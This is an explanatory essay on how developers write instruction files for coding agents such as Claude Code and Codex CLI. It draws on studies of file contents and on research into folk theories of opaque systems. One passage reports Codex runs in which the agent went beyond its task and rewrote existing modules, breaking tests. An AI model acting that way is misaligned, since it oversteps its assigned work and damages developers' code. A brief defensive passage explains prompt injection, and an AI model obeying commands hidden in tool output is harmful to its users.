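# Folk theories and ritual in how developers write instructions for coding agents

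## Instruction files and how they reach a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, run commands and change code by itself. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI all work this way. The developer types a task in ordinary language ("add a page that lists overdue orders"), and the agent searches the project, edits files, runs the tests and reports what it did. A session is one such conversation, which lasts until the developer closes the agent or clears the history.

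According to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at one time. Claude Code can keep some notes between sessions, but a developer who explained on Monday that the tests need a special command cannot count on the agent having that information in a new session on Tuesday.

The usual remedy is an instruction file, a text file for the agent that the software loads at the start of every session. Researchers also call it a "context file" or "rule file". A typical line gives a build command, a coding convention or a prohibition. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the file with the README, the traditional introduction to a project, which developers write for other people. Anthropic's help page *Give Claude context*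 compares the file to the briefing a new colleague gets on the first morning.

Each tool looks for particular file names. Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, list these for the five tools:

| Tool | Instruction files it loads |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | `CLAUDE.md` |
| Codex CLI | `AGENTS.md` |
| GitHub Copilot | `.github/copilot-instructions.md` and files in `.github/instructions/`; also `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md` |
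| Cursor | `AGENTS.md` and rule files in `.cursor/rules/`; formerly `.cursorrules` |
| Gemini CLI | `GEMINI.md` |

`AGENTS.md` is the closest to a common format. Codex adopted it in May 2025, and Copilot's coding agent followed that August (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*, 2025). Claude Code does not load it directly, so teams that use Claude Code alongside either tool often keep a short `CLAUDE.md` whose first line imports `AGENTS.md`.

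Here is an invented instruction file for an online shop written in Python. The numbers are there only for reference.

```
1. You are a senior Python engineer with 20 years of experience.
2. API handlers live in src/api/handlers/.
3. Run `make test-fast` before you finish. Plain `pytest` needs a database.
4. Use print() for progress messages.
5. Store amounts of money as whole cents.
6. Write clean, maintainable code.
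7. IMPORTANT: NEVER edit anything in generated/.
8. Think step by step before every change.
```

Lines 2 and 3 give facts that a newcomer to the project would need. Lines 1, 6 and 8 could appear unchanged in almost any Python project's file.

### The path of one line

Line 4 mentions `print()`, which puts text on the screen in Python. Suppose the team has since moved to `logging`, Python's standard module for recording messages, without updating the line.

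When the developer starts the agent from a terminal in the project's folder, the software around the model gathers the instruction files before the model receives anything. Claude Code starts from the current folder, walks up through the folders above it and joins every `CLAUDE.md` it finds, with the developer's personal file ahead of the project's. Codex CLI works downwards, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It takes the personal file first, then at most one file per folder from the top of the project to the current folder, and stops adding files at a default limit of 32 KiB. Our shop's file is far below that limit, so line 4 goes in word for word.

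Next the software assembles the prompt, the full text given to the model. The prompt begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that makes the agent. In Claude Code, the instruction file comes next, inside a message with the role "user", the same role as anything the developer types. Claude Code puts a preamble in front of the file, which Xu and Wu (2026) reproduce in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. It includes the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly". Codex CLI also puts the file in a user message, under a heading with the project's path and inside a tag named INSTRUCTIONS, but it adds no such emphatic text. According to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Codex places a message about which folders the agent may write to before the instruction file's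 message, and one naming the current folder after it. The task itself comes after all of this.

The model then outputs either a final reply or a request for a tool call, in this case to open `inventory.py`. The software opens the file, appends its contents to the prompt as tool output, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The file includes a line such as `logger.info("received %d items", quantity)`. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting another tool, which can take hundreds of calls. Line 4 stays in the prompt throughout. When a session gets so long that the software must condense the conversation, Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file from disk and reinserts it.

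When the model writes a progress message for the new feature, the prompt contains two conflicting pieces of evidence about how this project reports progress. Line 4 is in a user message near the top, and the existing code appears further down as tool output.

### Why the line usually outranks the code

Model makers train their models to handle this kind of conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. The document's own fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages, and default guidelines that context can override. Tool output comes last and has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. "Developer" here means whoever builds an application on the model. The instructions a programmer writes in an `AGENTS.md` for Codex have a user's authority.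 When two instructions have the same rank, the later one takes precedence, so a typed request to "use logging here" should override line 4.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition of the spec in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the previous one and judged them similar in practice.

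Tool output ranks lowest for security reasons. Agents open web pages and files that strangers wrote, and an attacker can hide a command in one of them, which is called prompt injection. A model that obeyed whatever its tools returned would be easy to hijack. But the ranking depends on where a text arrives, regardless of whether it is true. The words "use print() for progress messages" count as an instruction in `AGENTS.md` but only as information in an ordinary style guide that the agent opens.

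Xu and Wu think this ranking explains why the agents they tested mostly followed outdated lines that the code contradicted. The explanation fits their results, but they did not compare the same line delivered as an instruction and as tool output, which would have isolated the cause. The role of training therefore remains an inference.

A high rank also does not guarantee compliance. Anthropic describes `CLAUDE.md` as context rather than enforced configuration, and warns that Claude may not follow the instructions in it, especially if they are vague or conflict.

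### Same file, same task, different result

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software ordinarily draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In a chat the answers may differ only in wording, but in an agent the differences build on each other. For example, one run might open `inventory.py` first while another opens the tests. The two prompts then contain different tool output, which affects every later draw because each draw depends on all the text before it.

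An agent that seems reliable at each step can still fail often on a long task. Suppose a task requires twenty correct choices, and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time. If the choices were independent, the agent would complete the task correctly in about 54% of runs. This is only an illustration, since real agents can notice a failing test and fix the mistake.

Xu and Wu ran Codex CLI twice on each of 40 small projects, each time from a fresh copy, with the same instruction file and the same task. In 20 of the 80 runs, spread across 12 projects, the agent went beyond its task and rewrote existing modules to match the file. Since each project had only two runs, the agent must have done this both times in eight projects and once in the other four. Seventeen of the 20 rewrites broke the project's original tests, and no other Codex run failed. So in at least one of those four projects,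 and possibly all of them, the same file and task produced working code on one run and broken code on the other.

In everyday work, the developer words each task differently, the code changes between tasks, and the model may have been updated. These differences add to the variation from random token sampling.

The developer sees very little of how the agent used the instructions. The agent receives all eight lines of the shop's file together and returns one set of changes and a closing message. If the agent ran `make test-fast`, line 3 may have caused it, or the agent may have found the command in the project's build file and would have run it anyway. To check which files were loaded, a developer can ask Codex CLI for a summary of the current instructions or use the command `/memory` in Claude Code to list the files in use. These checks are worth making because a file in the wrong folder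 has no effect, but they don't show whether the text changed what the agent did. The developer can ask the agent why it did something, but the answer is also generated text and may not match what drove the choice.

To find out whether a line works, a developer would have to run the agent several times without it, and hardly anyone does that in the middle of a working day. The vendors' advice doesn't call for it either. Anthropic's help page suggests adding a line when Claude has got something wrong twice, and OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends putting a prompting pattern in `AGENTS.md` once it "works". Both are reasonable habits for a busy team. But if an agent makes a particular mistake in half of its runs, a line with no effect still has an even chance of being followed by a run without that mistake.

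### Folk theories, superstitions and rituals

Under these conditions, people form beliefs about how the agent works, as they would about any machine whose workings they cannot see. A folk theory is a user's informal explanation of how a system works, which guides how they use it. Line 1 may express the folk theory that a model writes better code when told that it is an expert. A superstition is behaviour that someone keeps up because a reward happened to follow it, though the behaviour did not cause the reward. A ritual is a fixed set of words or steps that people repeat although there is no known way it could produce the result.

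Nobody can sort the lines in the shop's file into these categories just by reading them. Line 8 would be a superstition if a developer added it after a bad run, got a good run by luck and has kept it ever since. If the agent makes fewer errors with the line than without it, the line is a useful instruction. A folk theory can also be correct.

### What the experiments measure

Many of the experiments on instruction files use SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 programming tasks that a Princeton-led team released in 2023. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of twelve open-source Python projects, paired with the change that the project's maintainers made to fix the problem. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix. A script then runs two groups of tests on the agent's work. Tests in the first group failed before the maintainers' fix and passed after it, so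 they show whether the agent solved the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the agent broke anything. A task counts as resolved only if both groups pass, and the resolution rate is the share of tasks resolved. Researchers often use smaller selections, such as the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which human programmers checked for fairness.

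The measure is objective and easy to repeat, but narrow. An agent that ignores line 4 and uses `logging` will usually pass the same tests as one that obeys it, so the resolution rate can stay steady even when behaviour changes a lot. The tasks also predate `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, so an experimenter has to write or generate the instruction file, and the result depends partly on the quality of that file.

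Two other quantities, adherence and the instruction effect, are more informative about a single line. Adherence is the share of applicable cases in which the agent's behaviour matches the instruction. The instruction effect is how often the behaviour occurs with the instruction minus how often it occurs without it. Suppose the agent runs `make test-fast` in 90% of sessions with line 3 in the file, so adherence is 90%. If the agent would have run the command in 85% of sessions without the line, the instruction effect is five percentage points, but if it would have done so in only 10%, the effect is 80 points. A developer who reads only the finished work sees an agent that nearly always runs the tests in both cases, and can't tell how much the line changed its behaviour.

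## What developers put in instruction files

The online shop's file is fictional, but tens of thousands of real ones are public. Many open-source teams keep theirs next to the code on GitHub, and since 2025 several research groups have collected these files and counted what they contain. The files come from repositories. A repository is a project's folder together with a record of every change to it. Programmers call each recorded change a commit, and researchers can use the commits to see when someone added or removed a line.

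### How many projects have an instruction file

In an early scan of 10,000 popular, mature repositories, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found instruction files in 466, about 5%. Galster and colleagues found them in 2,631 of 32,564 repositories in February 2026, about 8%. *GHAgentFiles*, by Cardoen, Mens and Decan, presents the largest collection so far. They searched 165,281 repositories in July 2026 and found current instruction files in 24,836, or 15%.

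The groups chose their repositories by different criteria, so the difference between 5% and 15% doesn't measure growth. Cardoen and colleagues extracted the full history of each file, so they could trace growth within their own sample. The number of instruction files rose slowly until June 2025, then faster, and faster still from December 2025. Growth slowed a little after April 2026.

Their dataset contains 142,294 file histories, but only 72,100 of these belong to instruction files. Most of the others belong to skills, which are instructions for one kind of job that the agent loads when it needs them. Skills are among the eight ways of configuring a coding agent that Galster and colleagues identified:

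| Mechanism | What it does | Share of the 1,305 repositories set up for Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Text that the software loads in every session | 94.6% |
| Settings | Options for how the tool behaves in this project | 15.6% |
| Commands | Shortcuts with which a developer sends a stored prompt | 11.3% |
| Skills | Instructions and material for one kind of job | 9.6% |
| Rules | Separate rule files, mainly for Cursor | 8.0% |
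| Subagents | Helper agents that work in a context of their own | 6.7% |
| MCP servers | Connections to outside tools and data | 4.5% |
| Hooks | Scripts that the software runs at fixed points in the agent's work | 3.2% |

Claude Code had no rules mechanism in this scheme, so the 8.0% must come from repositories that also configure another tool. The gap between the first and last rows matters more. Nearly all of these teams rely on text, and only about one in thirty has a script that runs regardless of what the model outputs.

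### Topics, counted by file

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed hand count of topics. They started with a public list of repositories to which coding agents had contributed code and kept the 8,370 that at least five GitHub users had starred (bookmarked). They searched the top folder of each for `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and Copilot's instruction file, and found 2,303 files in 1,925 repositories.

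The topic percentages come from a random sample of 332 of those files. Two people read each file and marked which of 16 topics it covered. They agreed on about 80% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest. Testing was the most common topic, covered in 75.9% of files. Next came implementation details (including code style) at 70.8%, architecture at 68.1%, the development process (such as how to write commits) at 65.1%, and build and run commands at 63.0%. Far fewer files covered the agent's role or behaviour (24.1%), security (14.8%) or performance (14.5%).

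Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers give agents few guardrails for secure or fast code. Five files in six had not even one line that the people classifying them counted as security. But the researchers acknowledge that a team can handle security in code review or with a scanning program and have no reason to mention it to the agent, so the figure is weak evidence of how secure the projects are.

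The files are of moderate length, with a median of 535 words for Copilot's file, 485 for `CLAUDE.md` and about 336 for `AGENTS.md`. The study's evidence that they are hard to read is weak. It comes from the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is calculated from the length of sentences and words. When one of the researchers rated 100 files by eye, the ratings correlated only weakly with the scores (a rank correlation of 0.19). Bare lists of commands scored as easy to read, while files that described the architecture in full scored as hard.

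### Topics, counted by line

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, counted individual rules instead of files. They took 486 `CLAUDE.md` files from a GitHub search and 193 Cursor files from *awesome-cursorrules*, a public collection of templates, and extracted 42,199 rules. They then removed fragments of under 30 characters, removed duplicates and capped each repository at 200 rules, which left 25,532. A language model sorted these into six categories:

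- Project-specific information, such as where the API key is: 64.9%
- Behaviour or persona, such as "think step by step": 10.8%
- Tools and process, such as running the tests before a commit: 8.9%
- Code style: 6.5%
- Architecture: 5.8%
- Safety, such as "do not modify unrelated files": 3.0%

These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. For architecture, the 68.1% in one study is the share of files with at least one passage on the topic, while the 5.8% in the other is the share of all rules that the model put under that heading. File percentages can add up to far more than 100, since the average file in the hand-read sample covered about six topics, but rule percentages have to add up to 100, so a topic that people write about at length lowers the share of every other topic.

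Jiang and Nam (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, counted both ways in the same material, the Cursor rule files of 401 open-source repositories:

| Kind of content | Share of repositories | Share of lines |
|---|---|---|
| The project's architecture, purpose and components | 71% | 26% |
| Quality assurance, including tests | 68% | 10% |
| General programming advice | 65% | 6% |
| How the model should behave | 36% | 2% |
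| Security | 34% | 2% |
| Persona | 18% | under 0.5% |

Security can appear in 34% of repositories but only 2% of lines. For example, if 100 repositories have 50 lines of rules each, and 34 of them have three lines on security, then security takes up 102 of the 5,000 lines. Nearly one in five repositories has a persona, but personas also make up very few lines because each is usually a single sentence at the top of a file.

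The studies also use different categories. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues use "security" to mean protecting the software from attack, while Zhang and colleagues use "safety" to mean limits on what the agent may touch. The shop's line 7, on the folder `generated/`, would therefore count as safety in the second study but not as security in the first.

Some of the choices in the rule count probably affected its results. Jiang and Nam found that 28.7% of all lines were exact duplicates of other lines, and that the proportion was higher among instructions about the model's behaviour. Removing duplicates therefore shrinks that category, so 10.8% may understate how often such lines appear in actual files. Labelling errors could instead make the figure too high. Zhang and colleagues checked their model against human labels on 200 rules and found 87% agreement, which is decent overall but leaves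 small categories uncertain. If one in twenty of the project-specific rules belonged under safety, the share for safety would double. Text about the agent's role seems especially hard for a model to label. When Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had GPT-5 classify their 332 files, human readers had not given that label to two thirds of the files it marked as containing such text. That study used a different model and different definitions, so its result is only a reason to treat the 10.8% as rough.

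Of the files in the rule count, 28% are templates that people wrote for others to copy. Some of these may never have been used to instruct an agent on a real project.

### Five ways to word the same instruction

Mohsenimofidi and colleagues looked at wording as well as subject. They read the 50 sections on coding conventions in their `AGENTS.md` files and found five forms. The shop's line 7 could take any of them:

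- Descriptive: "A script produces the files in generated/."
- Prescriptive: "Change the templates and run the script again."
- Prohibitive: "Never edit anything in generated/."
- Explanatory: "Don't edit generated/, because the next build overwrites it."
- Conditional: "If a generated file is wrong, correct its template."

The descriptive version contains no request, so the agent has to work out what follows from it. The prohibitive version rules out one action but gives no alternative. The conditional version is the most helpful to an agent that has to change something in the folder. The study does not report how often each form occurs and did not test whether agents respond to them differently.

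### How the files change

Half of the 155 `AGENTS.md` files in that study had never changed after their first commit, and another 23% had changed once. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 59% of `AGENTS.md` files and 67% of `CLAUDE.md` files had more than one commit. A file that has changed once has two commits, so the comparable `AGENTS.md` figure from the first study is 50%, which is fairly close to 59%. The second study had also selected repositories where agents were already in use.

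When developers edit an instruction file, they mostly add to it. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen later commits, of which 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and 19 removed some (a commit could do more than one of these). The median commit to a `CLAUDE.md` file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ten `AGENTS.md` files with the longest histories. Across 169 commits, 78 added instructions to existing sections and 23 removed instructions, while 26 added whole sections and two removed them. According to its commit message, one of the removals in rsyslog, a program that collects system logs, was meant to stop the agent from running a certain style-checking script.

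In the larger dataset, Cardoen and colleagues counted 239,240 versions of 72,100 instruction files, a little over three per file including the first. They describe removal of files as infrequent in any given week, but about 19% of the instruction files that had ever existed were missing from the latest version of their repositories. Some of those teams may have merged one file into another rather than given up on it, and the counts don't separate the two cases. The published figures also cover only whole files, so they don't show how many lines people deleted. Where additions outnumber deletions this clearly, old lines accumulate and some will go out of date.

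Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also tried to infer why people edit the file. The median gap between commits to it was about a day for Claude Code and Codex and nearly three days for Copilot. They argue that developers who were adjusting the wording until the agent behaved would commit in quick succession, so the edits more likely reflect new needs that arise as the project goes on. This inference is shaky because a developer can try four wordings in an afternoon and commit only the last. The gap would also be about a day if someone added a line each time the agent had a bad run, which is more or less what the vendors recommend.

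### Sorting the lines of a file

When judging a particular file, it is more useful to classify its lines by what they could contribute than by topic. A topic such as "architecture" covers both a folder list the agent could quickly produce itself and a design decision recorded nowhere else. Five classes are enough: facts the agent could find, facts it could not find, checkable rules, general exhortations, and statements about the agent's character.

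To sort a file, first split any line that does two jobs. Then look at what each part is about. If it describes the agent ("You are..."), it is a statement about character. If it describes the project, ask whether the agent could learn the same thing by opening files and running commands in the repository. If it asks for something, imagine two reviewers with the agent's changes and the list of commands it ran. If they would agree on whether the agent complied, the line is a checkable rule, and if they could argue about it, it is an exhortation. The shop's file comes out like this:

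| Line | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Senior Python engineer | Agent's character | It describes the agent and nothing in the project |
| 2. Handlers in `src/api/handlers/` | Fact the agent could find | A folder listing shows it |
| 3, first half. Run `make test-fast` | Checkable rule | The list of commands settles it |
| 3, second half. `pytest` needs a database | Fact the agent could find | One failed run reveals it |
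| 4. Use `print()` | Checkable rule | A search of the new code settles it |
| 5. Money as whole cents | Checkable rule | New amounts either are whole numbers of cents or are not |
| 6. Clean, maintainable code | General exhortation | Reviewers could disagree about almost any change |
| 7. Never edit `generated/` | Checkable rule | The commit lists every changed file |
| 8. Think step by step | General exhortation | Nothing in the changes would settle it |

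Some of these are judgement calls. The second half of line 3 may still be worth keeping, because a failed test run wastes time in every session. If the existing code already stores every price in cents, the agent could copy that pattern, so line 5 would overlap with a findable fact. A checkable rule can also be wrong. Line 4 is as easy to check as any line in the file, but it is out of date.

The file has no line that clearly states a fact the agent could not find. "The warehouse scanners can't read order numbers longer than eight digits" would be such a line if nothing in the code mentioned the scanners. Line 7 may rest on such a fact. If the program that writes `generated/` belongs to another team and sits in another repository, the agent can't discover that the program will overwrite any edits, and including this reason would improve the file. Jiang and Nam found some examples among notes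 on recent changes, such as a remark that a project no longer needs an add-on. They judge that the information in such notes is usually not obvious from the code. These notes appeared in 17% of repositories but made up only about 1% of lines.

None of these studies reports how many lines fall into each of the five classes. The 64.9% of rules that Zhang and colleagues call project-specific must include both findable and unfindable facts, in unknown proportions. Jiang and Nam's largest category, with 26% of lines, covers architecture, purpose and components. These lines often explain what particular files and folders are for, and Jiang and Nam say it is unclear whether this helps more than letting the tool index the project itself. The 6% on general programming is mostly exhortation, such as "Maintain module separation of concerns", which they say any experienced developer already knows. For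 rules, *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) comes closest to the division used here, since it sorts 14,902 candidate instructions partly by whether a commit could show that the agent followed them.

### What the counts leave open

A line's popularity is not evidence that it works. Three quarters of the hand-read files include instructions on testing, but those instructions could be very useful, useless or slightly harmful. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of popular repositories, explicitly makes no claims about effects. Jiang and Nam think the rules they read are based mainly on developers' intuition.

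Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also measured agents' code before and after two projects added a rule to indent by four spaces. In rsyslog, which used Claude Code, 208 of 342 relevant lines (61%) broke the rule beforehand, and 939 of 8,516 (11%) did so afterwards. In the other project, which used Copilot, the rate fell from 20% to 8%. The rule may well have caused part of the large drop in rsyslog, but the study had no comparable project without the rule, and the models may have changed in the meantime. A team is also most likely to write such a rule after a run of badly indented code, when chance alone would often bring some improvement. The researchers themselves say that two cases can't establish the cause.

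All of these samples come from public code, and Galster and colleagues warn that companies may do things differently in private. Most of the studies also favour projects with many stars or long histories, so small and new projects are underrepresented. Having a file does not prove that anyone uses it, although 72% of the repositories with some agent configuration in Galster and colleagues' sample also had commits written by an AI. Developers normally keep their personal instruction files on their own computers, outside any repository, so these counts would miss them. Habits such as using a favourite persona or writing warnings in capitals may be more common in those files than in ones that colleagues review.

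## The beliefs about agents behind the instructions

Many of the rules that Jiang and Nam attribute to intuition probably rest on some belief about the agent. A developer who writes "NEVER" in capitals presumably thinks that capitals make a difference, and may have an idea why. Researchers studied such beliefs long before coding agents existed, first about household devices and later about social media. Their work helps explain how someone can be wrong about how a machine works and still use it successfully.

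### A thermostat that works like a tap

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, called such beliefs folk theories. They are "folk" because a group shares them and learns them from daily life or from one another. They are "theories" because they cover many similar situations, yield predictions and guide what people do. Kempton contrasted them with the theories specialists learn from scientific literature and controlled experiments.

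His case was the home thermostat. He interviewed 30 Michigan households about how they managed energy, then held eight more interviews, with 12 people, about thermal comfort and the thermostat. He found two theories of how the thermostat works. In the feedback theory, it senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room at the chosen level. Heating engineers consider this simplified but essentially right. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, as a tap controls water. A man called Bill compared it to a car's accelerator. In a cold house, he might turn the dial far up to get heat quickly, then turn it down. But the furnace runs at one speed, so setting the dial to 30 °C doesn't bring the air to 20 °C any sooner than setting it to 20 °C.

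Two of the 12 people held the full valve theory and at least three more held part of it. Kempton combined this result with two other small surveys and estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least some of the theory. The estimate is rough because, in one of the surveys, the share of students who would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on what the interviewers had asked them just before.

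Kempton also had two years of hourly thermostat records from 26 townhouses in New Jersey. In one house, people changed the setting when they got up, went out or had a meal. In another, they changed it at least once an hour whenever someone was awake, which he attributed to the valve theory. But he had not interviewed these families, and he acknowledged that a quarrel about the temperature could have produced the same record. Inferring a developer's belief from a line in an instruction file is just as hard.

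The valve theory persists because it often leads people to do the right thing. It implies that they should turn up the heat in colder weather, which helps in many houses because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold. It also correctly implies that a higher setting burns more fuel, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat to the outside. One man who held the more accurate feedback theory wrongly insisted, according to his wife, that turning the heat down saved nothing because the furnace would have to warm everything up again. The valve theory's main drawbacks are needless fiddling with the dial and wasted fuel when someone forgets to turn it back down.

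Whether a developer's explanation for an instruction is correct is a separate question from whether the instruction helps. Suppose a developer adds "Write a plan before you edit", believing that it makes the agent concentrate. The line might instead help because the written plan stays in the prompt and influences everything the model generates afterwards.

### Guessing at a hidden algorithm

Coding agents are closer to social media feeds than to thermostats in how much users can learn about their workings. A feed's users see only the results and get little information about how the system produces them, while a curious owner can take the cover off a thermostat.

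In *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, Eslami and colleagues (2016) interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative displays of what the feed's algorithm had selected. The researchers' tool set each person's feed beside everything their friends had posted, according to the Quartz article *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*. The participants had ten theories about how the feed worked. Some thought it favoured friends they often interacted with, or posts that already had many likes. One was convinced that plain text reached more people than a post with a photo, and another suspected Facebook chose at random.

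The researchers then asked participants how they would change what appeared in their feeds. Eight could think of no way, and the others drew on only two of the ten theories. One was the theory about interacting with friends, and the other was that the feed responds to Facebook's own settings, such as the option to hide a post. Both theories suggest something to do, whereas a person who thinks the selection is random has nothing to try. Developers may likewise act mostly on beliefs about agents that suggest adding or rewording a line, since those are the easiest to act on.

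People also have theories about systems they have never used. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported, wrongly, that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one sorted by an algorithm. In *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected the 102,827 English-language tweets posted under #RIPTwitter over five days. They and their assistants sorted about 10,000 by hand and trained software to classify the rest. Most of the theories were vague and treated "the algorithm" as an outside force that would change Twitter. People who expressed more specific theories of how it would work also tended to react in more specific ways.

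DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz define folk theories broadly enough to include even an opinion about a system's consequences. For instruction files, a narrower definition that requires some idea of how the system works is more useful, because a developer can use that idea to predict when a line should help or fail.

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues give the fullest account of how these theories form. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 and had them arrange cards to show what they thought determined who would see their posts. About nine in ten drew on what they had noticed on the platform, and half combined this with what they had heard from friends or read elsewhere.

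One participant, whose Instagram photos were getting little attention, noticed that search results seemed to depend on hashtags. After they added hashtags, more people responded, and they concluded that hashtags mainly determined who saw a photo. DeVito and colleagues call a theory like this "good enough" because it served the person's purpose whether or not it was correct. Another participant had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the Facebook feed, and became sure when a boyfriend, who had got the idea from a Reddit post, said the same. The participant saw this as independent confirmation, but neither of them had any direct knowledge of the algorithm.

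When the researchers offered cards with new factors on them, 17 of the 28 participants were willing to revise their theories. Eight kept theirs, and they tended to rely on their own observations and inferences, with little input from others. Everyone who relied only on information from the platform also had above-average internet skills. Programmers are skilled users who watch their tools closely, so they might be especially prone to fixed theories, though a study of 28 young people at one university is weak evidence for that.

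### Controls that do nothing

If a false theory can feel satisfying, a developer's satisfaction with a line is poor evidence that it works. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people settings for adjusting a social media feed, some of which worked and some of which acted at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a setting, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often held themselves responsible. Developers may do the same when an agent ignores a line, and keep rewording it without considering whether any wording would work.

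The effect on satisfaction was much smaller in a later test. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, (2025) analysed the responses of 762 American adults who had browsed a Twitter feed for one minute with no setting, a slider that filtered posts by popularity, or a fake slider that only shuffled them. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale in the original study, but the largest difference between any two groups in the new one was about 0.13 points. People who moved a slider, real or fake, probably did feel slightly more in control.

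Hsu and colleagues suggest one explanation they could not rule out. The original experiment showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even the fake slider brought up new posts to read, which may have been a real benefit that the designers of the "placebo" had not intended. A line in a prompt that seems to do nothing could also have side effects, such as making the agent write longer answers.

### What developers think of their own theories

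Developers who write prompts for a living hold theories of the same kind, and many know how unreliable these are. For *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 developers, who had typically been programming for eight or nine years and had written about ten prompts each. Seventeen had the prompt they were discussing open during the interview. These prompts were parts of software products. For example, a program might send a model the same instructions with each new meeting transcript to get a list of tasks. Five of the developers were building agents.

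All 20 had formed a mental model of how the model would react to the prompt by running the prompt and looking at the output. When something went wrong, they formed a hypothesis about the cause and often added a rule to deal with it. Instruction files seem to grow in much the same way, since most edits to them add text.

The developers' conclusions sometimes contradicted each other. Nine put examples of good output into their prompts to improve the results, while three avoided examples because they thought the model would copy them too closely. Eleven said they were not always confident in their own mental models. One of them called the work "a science of faith", and another had never felt able to predict a model's behaviour and didn't expect to. Developers who had written dozens of prompts could still be unsure. Five developers relied partly on the model's explanations of its own output,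 although such explanations can be misleading.

They had also learned from company guides, courses, research papers, blogs, social media and expert colleagues. Six doubted that this advice had improved their prompts. One said that some of the official best practices "just straight up didn't work". Another suspected that best practices often made little difference but followed them anyway, assuming the experts knew better.

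In their prompts, four of the developers used capitals for emphasis, four repeated phrases and two avoided negative wording. One prompt included a mild threat that if the model revealed certain information, both it and the developer would get into trouble and someone's career would suffer. Another developer asked the model to explain code in text that a sixth grader could understand. The explanations came out too long, so the developer added that sixth graders don't really like reading, and "for some reason" the explanations got shorter.

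Liang and colleagues recorded what developers said and did not test whether any of these devices worked. They recruited partly through their own contacts, and the models mentioned in the interviews go back to GPT-3.5, which current models have long surpassed. They expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve. A follow-up study, *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used some of the same interview data, observed eight developers as they changed prompts, and surveyed 50 more. It lists 50 things developers need to know when they change a prompt. The 72 tools examined leave 16 of these uncovered, and most developers gather the information by hand even where a tool exists.

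Neither study is about instruction files, so applying the results to `AGENTS.md` is an inference. If anything, people who write such files have less evidence to work with. Several of the interviewed developers ran their prompts on a set of test cases, one of them on 50 to 100, and still had doubts. Someone writing an instruction file usually sees one run at a time, each on a different task.

### Six common theories

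Six theories about agents explain many of the choices developers make in instruction files. Some of the lines below come from the online shop's file, and the others are similar, invented examples.

| Theory | Typical line | Assumed mechanism | What would happen if it were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals command attention | "IMPORTANT: NEVER edit anything in generated/." | People use capitals for what matters most, and the model has learned this from their writing | The agent edits the folder less often than with the same words in ordinary type |
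| A stated role brings out skill | "You are a senior Python engineer with 20 years of experience." | The model learned from good and bad code, and the role steers it towards the good | The agent completes more tasks correctly with the line than without it |
| Agents overlook the middle of a file | "Remember: run `make test-fast`", repeated as the last line | The model draws more on the beginning and end of a long text | Adherence falls when the line moves from the top or bottom to the middle |
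| Agents follow short files better | "Keep this file under 60 lines." | Instructions compete for influence over what the model generates | Adherence to a line falls as unrelated lines join it |
| Naming a thing makes the agent use it | No mention of a tool that only a few tasks need | Words in the prompt make related words more likely in the output | The agent uses the tool more often in tasks that don't need it once the file mentions it |
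| A prohibition plants the idea | "Use `logging`" in place of "Don't use `print()`" | The forbidden word raises the chance of the behaviour, and "don't" fails to cancel this | The agent uses `print()` more often with the negative wording than with the positive one |

Most of these predictions need to be tested with some care, because the same observation could have another explanation. An agent that reads "You are a senior Python engineer" might write more formal comments and longer explanations without solving any more tasks. A developer who judges by the look of the code could then conclude that the role had worked. An irrelevant role, such as a senior pastry chef, would also be a useful comparison. If the agent did equally well with that role, the mention of engineering experience would have contributed nothing.

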